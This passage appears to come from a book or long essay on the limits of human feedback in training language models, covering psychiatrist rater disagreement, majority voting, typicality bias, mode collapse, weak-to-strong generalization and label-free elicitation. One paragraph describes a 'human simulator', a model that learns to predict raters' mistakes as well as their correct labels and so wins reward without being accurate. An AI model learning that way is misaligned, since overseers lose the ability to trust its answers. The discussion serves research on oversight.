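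In code review, the contractors sometimes lacked knowledge, and a specialist in the relevant library should catch more bugs. Programmers also share a standard for what counts as a bug, since they rarely disagree about a bug once they have seen it.

Mental health experts have knowledge but may not share a standard. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists scored 360 answers. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 had each answered the same 90 invented messages, on subjects such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and eating disorders. The psychiatrists had different specialities and approaches to treatment. They spent 90 minutes going over the scoring guide and practising together, then separately scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy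 and potential harm. They didn't know which model had written which answer.

Jafari and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than between the raters. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers commonly call anything below 0.40 poor. The psychiatrists' values ranged from 0.087 to 0.295.

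The lowest value was for "boundaries", which covers how clearly an answer states the limits of what an AI can offer. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Rater A gave 170 answers a 4, and Rater C gave 163 of those a 2. Interviews showed that they disagreed because Rater C gave high marks only if the answer explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not to a professional, whereas Rater A was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

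The three raters also had different overall priorities. Rater A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Rater B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and worried that someone who got a safe but cold answer would close the chat and not try again. Rater C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a single message rarely reveals. Jafari and colleagues regard all three positions as legitimate within psychiatry.

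These results probably overstate how much the psychiatrists would disagree in RLHF. This version of the intraclass correlation counts differences in strictness as disagreement, but strictness cancels out when a rater compares two answers. A psychiatrist who gives both answers a 2 for boundaries has no preference between them on that point, so doesn't contradict a colleague who prefers one. The correlation also falls when the answers are similar in quality, because there is less real difference to detect. On average, scores were only about half a point from the three psychiatrists' mean.

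Still, the interviews suggest that the raters would choose different answers as well as give different scores. Rater B might prefer a warm answer without a disclaimer to a formal answer with one, and Rater C might prefer the reverse. The paper describes 5 as the best score on every scale, so Rater C's scores for potential harm, which were the highest, would mean that Rater C saw the least danger. But the paper takes them to mean that Rater C saw the most, and claims on that basis that Rater C's scores fit together.

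Some of the disagreement may come from missing information. Jafari and colleagues note that clinicians often disagree even about patients they have met. In field trials of the current American diagnostic manual, agreement corrected for chance ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. Jafari and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgement predicted suicide risk only slightly better than chance. A psychiatrist who scores one answer to one message knows even less about the person and doesn't find out what happened to them afterwards.

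The experiment shows that certified experts with a shared scoring guide can still apply quite different standards. Because it had three raters and no lay group, it can't show whether psychiatrists judge these answers better than other people would.

### Where judging is easier than doing

Saunders and colleagues use hash functions to show how widely the gap in difficulty between doing a task and judging it can vary. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters. Checking someone's calculation of a hash essentially means redoing it, so judging is no easier than doing. But finding a text that produces a given string can be practically impossible, while checking a proposed text is quick.

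Some tasks are hard to do but easy to judge, such as performing a backflip or solving a puzzle whose answer is easy to check. For these tasks, the raters' own skill hardly matters. Training can reward performance far beyond their ability, as long as the policy produces good attempts often enough for the raters to choose them.

Judging a summary of a long passage takes much of the work of writing one, because the rater has to read the passage first. Finding a security hole in unfamiliar code likewise takes much of the knowledge needed to write the code safely. Raters' choices can still improve a model on these tasks, as the Reddit summaries show, but training won't reliably penalise errors that raters overlook.

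A critic or a better-informed rater can raise the limit. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security flaw that nobody has discovered. Human ratings alone would never penalise code for containing it. A critic that described the flaw might convince a person who would never have found it, so training could reward what people can verify and not just what they notice unprompted. This works only if the criticism is easier to check than the original answer. If a model proposes a way to solve climate change, checking a criticism of the proposal may require answering a difficult question in economics, which may in turn depend on predictions about the effects of climate change.

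Advice to someone in distress raises a different problem, because raters may disagree about what makes it good. Rater A and Rater C may each recognise an answer they consider good, and a model could learn to write answers that satisfy either of them better than that psychiatrist's would. But however much their ability to judge improved, a developer still wouldn't know which of the two to satisfy.

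## Whether raters' mistakes average out

Where a question has a right answer, disagreement between raters can help. If raters make different mistakes, the mistakes partly cancel out, and a model that learns from all of the raters can be more accurate than any one of them. If they all make the same mistake, nothing cancels it. (When raters disagree because they hold different values, as the psychiatrists did, there may be no right answer for a vote to find.)

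Suppose 11 raters compare the same two answers. Each picks the better one 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that one rater's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority will be right about 75 per cent of the time. With 101 such raters, the figure is about 98 per cent. But if each rater is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of 11 will be right about 25 per cent of the time, which is less often than a single rater.

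Developers don't need to hold such votes, because training the reward model averages over raters' choices. OpenAI had only one rater for most of InstructGPT's comparisons. Raters may have judged thousands of pairs in which only one answer contains an arithmetic error, and the reward model has to fit all those choices with the same parameters, so a rater who misses the error in one pair has little effect on the scores. When a kind of error rarely comes up, there are fewer correct choices to offset raters' mistakes about it.

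### How tuning enlarges a small majority

Take two answers that the starting model gives equally often, and suppose that 60 per cent of comparisons favour the better one. The Bradley–Terry model fits those comparisons when the better answer leads by

ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.405

points. According to the formula for the optimal policy, tuning then multiplies the odds of the better answer by exp(0.405 / β). With β at 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the tuned model gives the better answer 60 per cent of the time, exactly as often as raters chose it. With β at 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1 and the model gives the better answer about 98 per cent of the time. It is then as reliable as a majority of 101 raters, although each rater is wrong two times in five.

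If 60 per cent of comparisons favour the worse answer, the same training makes the model give that answer 98 per cent of the time. A low β enlarges any majority preference the reward model has learned, including a mistaken one.

The example also assumes enough comparisons for the recorded share to be close to 60 per cent. With only 11 comparisons, there would be a one in four chance that most of them favoured the worse answer. With β at 0.1, even a six-to-five split in favour of the worse answer would make the model give that answer about 86 per cent of the time.

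The starting model matters too. If it gave the better answer only 1 per cent of the time, a 60 per cent majority and a β of 0.1 would raise that to about 37 per cent.

### Chess players and the model that copied them

A model can get the benefit of a vote by imitation, without a reward model. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues showed this with chess in *Transcendence* (2024). They took records of about a billion games played on the website Lichess in 2023 and trained several small language models to predict the next character in the list of moves. Each model was trained only on games between players rated below a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data didn't include board positions, the rules of chess or the players' ratings.

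The researchers then varied the temperature, which controls how a model chooses among its predictions. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as it predicts a player would. Near 0, it almost always plays the move to which it gives the highest probability. Temperature has much the same effect as β. Under the usual definition, a model that gives the better of two answers 60 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 gives it about 98 per cent of the time at 0.1.

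Each model played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three levels of difficulty. It lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though Zhang and colleagues put the first at about 1450 elsewhere in the paper. On scales of this kind, a player rated 500 points above an opponent can expect to score roughly 95 per cent against them. The models outperformed the players they were trained on only at low temperatures, and the model trained on players rated up to 1500 never did.

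To see where the improvement came from, the researchers looked at positions from 100 games the 1000 model played against the weakest level of Stockfish. They used Stockfish to judge the moves the model would choose at three temperatures. All figures are percentages.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Move is Stockfish's first choice | Move is in its top three | Move is in its top five |
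|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 40.0 | 29.6 | 54.3 | 66.9 |
| 0.75 | 38.8 | 25.1 | 47.8 | 60.4 |
| 1.0 | 37.8 | 22.6 | 44.0 | 56.3 |

Lowering the temperature gains only about two percentage points per move on average, but more than five in some positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weak players often play reasonably well until they blunder at a critical moment. If they blunder in different ways, the good move is still the most common one.

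At a temperature of 1, a model that imitates the players perfectly chooses each move as often as they do on average. Its expected score is therefore the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best player's. As the temperature falls towards 0, the model comes to play only the move that the players choose most often on average. It then beats every player if those moves score better than the best player's.

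Suppose two chess players each find the right move 45 per cent of the time. Otherwise, one moves a rook to the wrong square and the other loses a bishop. Averaged across the two players, the right move has a probability of 45 per cent and each mistake 27.5 per cent. At a temperature near 0, the model always plays the right move, although both players usually get it wrong. If both players made the same mistake, it would have a probability of 55 per cent and the model would always make it.

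Zhang and colleagues think that the 1500 model failed to improve on its players because their mistakes were not varied enough. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player who makes random errors. In positions that came up more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, players' moves varied less in the sets of games with higher rating caps. However, these positions were mostly from openings and endgames, since almost every position in the middle of a game is unique. The model itself could also be the limit. The two successful models stopped at about 1500 as well, and a small network that isn't shown the board may not be able to play much better, whatever games it is trained on.

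Karpathy's reply about the 200 people who disagree over whether an object is blue or yellow describes a model at a temperature of 1. The chess results show that, at a lower temperature, a model can do better than the people it imitates. But the model only became more consistent at choosing moves that people already play. Zhang and colleagues say their results give no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

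### Sources who know different things

A model can overcome more than random errors. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study three ways a model can outperform everyone who wrote its training data. They invented a world of fictional people and places, created simulated experts who each knew some facts about it, and trained language models on what the experts wrote.

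In one experiment, each expert knew 20 per cent of the facts and was wrong about the rest. A model trained on 100 such experts answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at a temperature of 0. Most of its training data was false, but the experts' errors were random, so the false answers were spread over many names while the true answer kept coming up. Raters who compare two answers have only one way to be wrong, so they need to be right more than half of the time for their mistakes to average out.

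Abreu and colleagues point out that people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it, so the most common answer may be wrong. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90 per cent of the time in their own field and 40 per cent in the other's, which averages 65 per cent across both. If each wrote 90 per cent of their text about their own field, a model that simply imitated the text would be right 85 per cent of the time. If they wrote equally about both fields, it would be right 65 per cent of the time, no better than either of them. In the experiments, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts, if there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own areas.

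A model may also combine facts that different people know, even if no one knows them all. If one expert knows who wrote a book and another knows where that writer was born, the model could work out where the book's author was born. This proved harder, and a model with a billion parameters answered 34 per cent of such questions correctly, against 20 per cent for a simple guessing strategy. It answered more than 60 per cent correctly when it could write out the intermediate step.

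These experts only wrote text, and Abreu and colleagues did not test ratings. The equivalent for raters would be judging answers on subjects they know. A developer who assigns prompts to raters at random loses that advantage.

### Mistakes that raters share

Adding raters helps only with errors that differ from rater to rater. In the earlier example, each rater is right 60 per cent of the time. That average could come from being right 70 per cent of the time on 80 per cent of the questions, and only 20 per cent of the time on the rest because of a common misconception.

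| Number of raters voting | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 74% |
| 101 | 98% | 80% |

With 11 raters, the two cases look almost the same. With 101, the misconception determines the answer to nearly every question it affects, and adding more raters won't raise the figure above 80 per cent. Errors of this kind produce a positive floor in Rodriguez Dominguez's theorem.

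Raters can also share a bias about style. The best-known example is the preference for longer answers, which OpenAI had to adjust for in its Reddit project. This preference isn't always a mistake, because a longer summary can include more of the post. But suppose that when two answers are equally good and one is twice as long, raters choose the longer one 60 per cent of the time. If the starting model writes versions of 100, 200 and 400 words equally often, tuning with β at 0.1 will make it write the 400-word version about 98 per cent of the time. More raters would only measure the preference more precisely. A developer can adjust for length, but only if they know to look for that bias.

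### The preference for familiar wording

Raters also seem to prefer familiar wording. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They base the idea on psychological research which found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to find easy-to-read text more truthful. They measure how typical an answer is by the probability a base model gives it, since a base model has learned what text usually looks like.

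They tested the idea on HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each answer for correctness and overall helpfulness, using 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and the same correctness score. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. When one answer was more typical by one standard deviation, the odds of raters favouring it were 1.42 or 1.47 to 1, depending on the base model. At those odds, it would win 59 or 60 per cent of comparisons, about the same majority as in the earlier examples.

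In four other datasets, the preferred answer was also the more typical one in 54 to 62 per cent of pairs. GPT-4 made the choices in one of these datasets, so replacing human raters with a model doesn't necessarily remove the bias.

But two equally correct answers can differ in quality. Clear, well-organised writing may be more predictable and more helpful, and a rater who prefers it isn't making a mistake. The results show that raters reward typical text, but they don't show how much of that reward is undeserved.

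To work out what this does to a model, Zhang, Yu and colleagues split the reward into the answer's true value and a bonus for typicality:

reward = true value + α × log(starting probability)

The number α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives

best probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true value / β)

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. Any power above 1 makes the most likely answers even more likely. Suppose someone asks for the name of a US state, and the starting model says California 50 per cent of the time, Texas 30 per cent and Ohio 20 per cent. If α is 0.57, tuning with β at 1 changes these to about 59, 27 and 14 per cent. With β at 0.1, they become about 97, 3 and 0.2 per cent, so a user would almost never see Texas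 or Ohio, although both are correct.

The researchers estimated the value of 0.57 from HelpSteer with one of the base models. They used the average probability per token, so the value fits this formula directly only when answers are one token long. For a story or an essay, the calculation shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

The bias can also work against a better answer. With α at 0.57, an answer that the starting model gives a tenth as often as its rival receives 1.3 points less reward for typicality. To earn the same total reward, it would have to be good enough to win 79 per cent of comparisons judged by unbiased raters. An original answer that is only slightly better would lose, and a perfectly accurate reward model would reproduce that result. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that collecting more preference data does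 not remove such effects.

### Whether raters are what narrows a model's range

Tuned models often give less varied answers than base models, a problem known as mode collapse. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured it in Tulu 3, a family of open models whose developers released versions from each stage of training. The researchers asked the 70-billion-parameter models to continue poems and scored how much the results differed in meaning, where 100 per cent is the maximum. The base model scored 45.4 per cent. The score fell to 20.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and to 10.8 per cent after DPO, the step that uses preferences.

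So the model had already lost more than half its variety before preference training, which then roughly halved what was left. Typicality bias in comparisons can't explain the earlier loss. Findings differ on which stage matters most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that the stage with the largest loss differs between model families, and that some models are more varied than the text they should match.

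Some repetition has a more specific cause. Many models keep writing stories about a character called Elias and a lighthouse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced this pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) attributes another kind of narrowing to training models to follow instructions. When researchers asked models to choose evenly between several options, the models gave the same one more than 94 per cent of the time.

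Whatever the cause, much of the variety is still in the model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues recovered some of it by asking for five answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer. With this prompt, the Tulu model kept about two thirds of the base model's variety after DPO, compared with about a quarter when they asked for a single poem. In another test, three ordinary requests for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" produced three stories in which a woman called Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. The new prompt produced one about an email from an old friend, one about the last star going out and one about a DJ who collapses mid-song. The narrowing therefore limits what the model writes by default more than what it can write.

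## Whether a strong model learns more than its raters' labels contain

A base model can draw many distinctions before any rater judges its answers. It may have learned from its training text to tell true claims from false ones, or working code from broken code. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argue that a model able to write complicated code should also be able to tell whether the code does what the user asked. In that case, raters' labels only have to show the model that the developer wants good code, which it can already recognize. The model could then apply its own standard even where the raters were wrong.

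Suppose, with invented figures, that a base model can apply 1,000 unrelated concepts to an answer, including a concept of accuracy that is right 90 per cent of the time. Raters label 1,000 answers as accurate or inaccurate, and 70 per cent of their labels are right. If the raters' mistakes are independent of the model's, its concept of accuracy will match about 660 of the labels. An unrelated concept will match about 500, and the best match among the other 999 will usually reach only about 550. Training can therefore pick out accuracy even though 300 labels are wrong, and the resulting model is right 90 per cent of the time.

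As with a vote, this depends on raters' random errors cancelling out. But unlike a vote, a model that has learned the right concept can also apply it to subjects that no rater labelled or understood.

The same process can pick out the wrong concept. If raters called 85 per cent of confident answers accurate and 85 per cent of hesitant ones inaccurate, "sounds confident" would agree with 850 of the 1,000 labels, many more than accuracy would. A concept such as "what a rater would say" would match best, because it fits the raters' mistakes as well as their correct labels. Theorists call a model that learns this a human simulator.

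### What tuning changes

Comparisons of models before and after tuning suggest that much of what a tuned model does was already present in the base model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Lin and colleagues, which found that base models and their tuned versions choose nearly the same words as they write. Most of the differences were in stylistic words, such as those that link one sentence to the next.

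This supports the claim that tuning mostly sets style, but counting changed words can't establish it, because changing a single name, such as "Zuma" to "Ramaphosa", can make a wrong answer correct.

Wen and colleagues also cite a 2025 comparison by Yue and colleagues, who gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a success if any attempt was right. With enough attempts, base models did as well as their tuned versions or better, even when the tuning had used automatic checks of correctness. This suggests that tuning made the models more likely to give right answers they could already produce, which is a large benefit to a user who gets one answer. However, a base model with hundreds of attempts may reach some right answers by luck.

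Prompting gives similar evidence. Burns and colleagues compared fine-tuning on correct labels with showing the model five correctly labelled examples in the prompt, using seven language tasks. The examples helped small models little, but on many of the tasks they worked about as well as fine-tuning for the largest models. Five examples are too few to teach much about a subject, so the largest models must have known most of it already.

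### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

To test whether a model can do better than its labels, researchers need a supervisor that makes mistakes and a set of correct answers to check against. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a small language model as the supervisor. They trained it on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. They use the term weak-to-strong generalisation for cases where the student becomes more accurate than the supervisor.

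They also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling for what the student might achieve. The main measure is the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student recovers:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor's labels are 60 per cent accurate, the student reaches 72 per cent and the ceiling is 80 per cent, the student has recovered 12 of a possible 20 points, or 60 per cent of the gap. A student that is no more accurate than its supervisor recovers none of the gap.

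The models were untuned members of the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. The results depended heavily on the task.

On 22 sets of language questions, on topics such as ethics, common sense and the mood of a text, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. On chess puzzles, which asked for the best move, students recovered more than 40 per cent of the gap when the supervisor was not much smaller, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap.

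The third task was reward modelling on the comparisons that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT. Students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap, and almost never more than 20 per cent, even when the supervisor was nearly as large as the student.

Reward modelling is the task closest to RLHF. The experiment tested whether a strong model can work out what people prefer from a weaker model's guesses, and it mostly could not. The result doesn't show whether a model can judge better than human raters, because the "correct" labels were the raters' own choices. The ceiling was therefore a model that predicted the raters as well as it could, and a strong model that picked better answers than the raters did would have scored lower.

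Burns and colleagues do not establish why reward modelling produced so much worse results than the language tasks. One possible reason is that the distinction between true and false statements appears in text of every kind, while the preferences of one company's raters depend partly on instructions that the base model has never seen.

Different training methods helped on different tasks, and none worked well on all three. For the language questions, the researchers added a term to the training objective that strengthened the student's confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share recovered from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. For chess, results improved when they trained a chain of models, each labelling examples for a slightly larger one. For reward modelling, they first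 trained the student to continue the conversations in the dataset, without using the raters' preferences, and this added 10 to 20 percentage points to the share recovered.

### When the student copies the mistakes

A student that fitted its labels perfectly would reproduce every mistake in them and recover none of the gap. Burns and colleagues expect this with unlimited training data, and they saw signs of it with limited data. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the labels once. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that peak requires the correct answers.

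Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some errors. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them. In another experiment with different kinds of error, students did better when the supervisor's mistakes were harder to imitate.

Human mistakes may be easier for a language model to imitate than a small model's mistakes. A base model learns from text that contains people's misconceptions, so it can probably predict a rater's mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic for this reason. They add that people had probably discussed many of the test questions online, which makes the answers easier to draw out than knowledge nobody has written down.

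Later work with open models found similarly uneven results. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) had GPT-2 label questions for Qwen-14B. The table gives percentages, and its last column shows the share recovered with the confidence term added.

| Questions | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Gap recovered | With confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science (SciQ) | 64.7 | 77.9 | 93.4 | 46 | 61 |
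| Reading comprehension (BoolQ) | 64.9 | 65.9 | 89.9 | 4 | −11 |
| Common sense about a text (CosmosQA) | 67.2 | 72.0 | 89.7 | 21 | 27 |

The supervisor was about equally accurate on all three sets, and the ceilings were similar, but the student recovered more than ten times as much of the gap on science as on reading comprehension. Label accuracy alone therefore can't predict how much a student will gain. On reading comprehension, the confidence term made the student worse than GPT-2.

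Lang and colleagues did better by training the student to predict whether it could answer a question correctly. Where it probably could, they used its own answer as the label instead of GPT-2's. This recovered 65, 15 and 35 per cent of the gap on the three datasets. However, this training required correct answers from other datasets.

### Why flawed labels can be enough

Theorists have tried to work out when a student can be expected to beat its supervisor. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions,

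student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between them

If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. If the student copies its supervisor exactly, the disagreement is zero and the bound is 0.30, which is no improvement. This result depends heavily on the assumptions, since a student could also disagree with its supervisor by making new mistakes.

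In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (May 2026), Yao, Wang and colleagues tested how pretraining affects a model's ability to outperform a weaker model that supplies its training labels. They used 154 copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two open models whose developers had saved copies at different points in pretraining. They trained each copy to predict which answers people preferred, using labels from a model with about a billion parameters. Only copies from later in pretraining outperformed the smaller model, and their accuracy rose as pretraining went on before levelling off.

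If the labels taught the preference from scratch, the length of the student's pretraining should matter much less. The experiment therefore supports the idea that labels draw on something the student already has.

Yao and colleagues also found that a student's success closely tracked how well a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to a network without changing it, could predict the preference from the student's internal activations. This correlation is less informative than it looks because the students were also simple classifiers on top of an unchanged network, so the two measurements differ mainly in the labels.

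Their mathematical model also suggests why accuracy levels off. It bounds the student's error by a quantity that falls during training towards a fixed level, and part of that level is

2φ² / μ²

Here φ measures how far the supervisor's consistent errors push training in the wrong direction, and μ measures how strongly the task pulls it back. More labels don't change either number, but halving φ would cut this part of the bound to a quarter. The bound is an upper limit, so the actual error could be lower.

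In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) prove something similar for a small two-layer network. Their model represents each answer as a list of d numbers, and the reward for a task depends on one direction in that d-dimensional space. Pretraining has narrowed the search to a smaller, s-dimensional space but hasn't found the direction. Labels from a weak model then let the strong model find it with roughly s^(3/2) examples. If d is 10,000 and s is 100, that is about 1,000 examples, ignoring constants, whereas a learner without this pretraining would need at least about 10,000.

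This shows how a limited number of flawed labels can locate a feature that pretraining has nearly found. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the student will find the direction more precisely than its supervisor did, so it explains elicitation better than it explains how a student outperforms its supervisor. Awano and Suzuki tested it only on artificial data.

### Reward models that fail on other people's preferences

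Most of these experiments tested students on the same kind of data they had trained on. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, also tested them on preferences from other datasets. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, each with its own prompts, answer style and rater instructions. A small model learned preferences from one dataset and labelled more of it to train a model with eight billion parameters, which then predicted the choices in the other two datasets on the same topic.

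Students often outperformed their supervisors on the dataset they were trained on but not on other datasets. For example, a Qwen student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its supervisor by 1.5 percentage points on that data but by only 0.5 points on another harmlessness dataset. A second Qwen student, trained with the confidence term on a different dataset, beat its supervisor on that dataset but did slightly worse than its supervisor on Anthropic's data.

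On its home dataset, that second student had recovered 1,537.5 per cent of the gap. The figure can be this large because the measure divides the student's improvement over its supervisor by the gap between supervisor and ceiling, which can be tiny. If the supervisor scored 80.0 per cent, the ceiling 80.1 and the student 81.5, the student would have recovered 1,500 per cent of the gap by improving 1.5 points. The measure is therefore useful only when the ceiling is well above the supervisor.

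Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels pulls the student away from broad ideas it learned earlier and towards quirks of one dataset. They therefore added a training penalty for changing the student's internal representation of an answer too much. For students trained on one helpfulness dataset, the penalty raised their lead over the supervisor from 0.6 to 4.4 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data. The penalty gave the best or joint best result in 41 of 60 comparisons. Even with it, a Qwen student trained on another dataset did 2.6 points worse than its supervisor on the Anthropic data.

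These failures may have occurred because the student learned superficial patterns instead of helpfulness. Or the student may have learned exactly what one group of raters meant by helpfulness, while the other dataset's raters meant something else. The accuracy figures are consistent with both explanations.

A different problem arises when the supervisor has to label unfamiliar material. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, compare this to a radiologist reading scans from a new type of machine. They trained image models on ordinary pictures and had them label pictures with 19 kinds of distortion. For 11 of the 19, the student trained on those labels was less accurate than its supervisor. Using several supervisors helped if the student could learn how much weight to give each one. The student usually gave the most weight to the most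 accurate supervisor, although it never saw the correct labels.

### Letting the model write the labels

If a base model already has the right concept, a developer might not need external labels to train it. Wen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, developed Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) to test this. ICM searches for a set of labels that is coherent according to the base model, then trains the model on them.

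ICM gives each possible set of labels a score:

score = α × (sum of log probabilities) − (number of contradictions)

The base model estimates how probable each example's label is, given all the other examples and their labels. The method adds up the logarithms of those probabilities, so the sum is highest when every label is easy to predict from the rest. With four labels, the sum is about −0.4 if the model gives each a probability of 90 per cent, and about −2.8 if it gives each 50 per cent. The number α sets how much this sum counts relative to contradictions.

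The search then works as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repair any contradictions between them.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the existing ones.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent combinations for that pair and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls, keep the change only occasionally, and less often for larger falls and later in the search.
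5. Continue until every example has a label, returning to earlier ones from time to time so that the model can correct them.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with four claims. The first is that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the second is the reverse. The other two are the same pair of claims about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. Only one claim in each pair can be true. If honesty and correct code are labeled more harmless, the labels fit a single idea, and the model can predict each from the others. Labeling lying and correct code as more harmless is also logically consistent, but those labels don't fit a single idea.

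The rule about contradictions mainly prevents a trivial solution in which every label is "true". A model can easily predict each label when all the others are "true", and without the rule the search nearly always produced this solution on one of the datasets.

The researchers tested ICM with Meta's Llama base models. The table shows how often the trained models gave the right label for each source of training labels.

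| Task | Existing labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

The existing labels were the correct answers for every task except Alpaca, where they were raters' choices. On the first three tasks, the same base models had the ability to judge, but they had often done no better than chance when the researchers simply asked them to.

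ICM's labels contained errors too, but models learned more from them than from equally accurate labels with random errors. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels work better because they follow what the model had already learned about the task. The model would probably have made ICM's errors anyway, so training on them does little further damage.

### What the comparisons with people show

On Alpaca, ICM beat labels from human raters by 2.5 percentage points, but the raters were at a disadvantage. Each training label came from one person, while each test label was the majority view of four. ICM therefore predicted the majority view better than single, unchecked judgements did. The researchers did not train a model on majority labels, which would have removed many of the raters' random errors. Because the test counted the majority view as correct, it couldn't show whether the model judged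 better than those four people.

GPT-4o's labels produced almost the same result on Alpaca as the raters' labels. Wen and colleagues suggest that the human feedback in GPT-4o's own training may limit how well it judges helpfulness. If so, raters can affect later models that were never trained on their labels, but one similar score is weak evidence for this.

The blog posts allow a fairer comparison because the bloggers reported their own gender, so the right answer didn't depend on any rater's opinion. Five native English speakers with long experience of reading and writing judged 100 pairs of posts and were right 60 per cent of the time. The model trained with ICM was right about 80 per cent of the time, the same as a model trained on correct labels. With only 100 pairs, the human figure could easily be off by several points, but it is unlikely to be off by 20.

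The researchers also showed the model 48 pairs that the same people had labelled. Only 53.8 per cent of those labels were right, and the model did clearly worse with them than with ICM. Here human labels held back the model's performance but didn't remove the ability, since ICM could still draw it out. However, the task suits a model because it depends on faint patterns across a huge number of texts, and people rarely find out whether their guesses about anonymous authors were right.

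### A Claude assistant without human labels

Wen and colleagues then used a version of ICM to train a general assistant. They had the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet label which answer in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. They trained a reward model on those labels and used it to tune an assistant through reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained a second assistant with a reward model built on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products.

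The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. It also improved faster during training, about 2.5 times as fast on chat. The researchers suspect that the human labels were better for mathematics and code, where answers are more clearly right or wrong.

A reward model from Anthropic's production system, based on Claude 4 Opus, graded the assistants' answers, and no people compared them. The two Claude models may well have learned similar standards for a good answer in pretraining. If so, the grader would give higher scores to an assistant that followed those standards, whether or not users preferred its answers. For mathematics and code, the researchers could have checked the answers directly.

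They also tested the reward models on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences. With 5,000 training pairs, the reward model based on human labels was more accurate on average than the one based on ICM. The difference was clearest on two difficult parts of the test, one about chat and one about mathematics. Most of the reward models did little better than chance on these parts, while the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66 per cent.

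This is the paper's best evidence that human labels can add something ICM does not find. Wen and colleagues accept that their method can't go beyond abilities the base model already has, and they expect good outside labels to work better in some cases. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, ICM instead did slightly better than 5,000 human labels.

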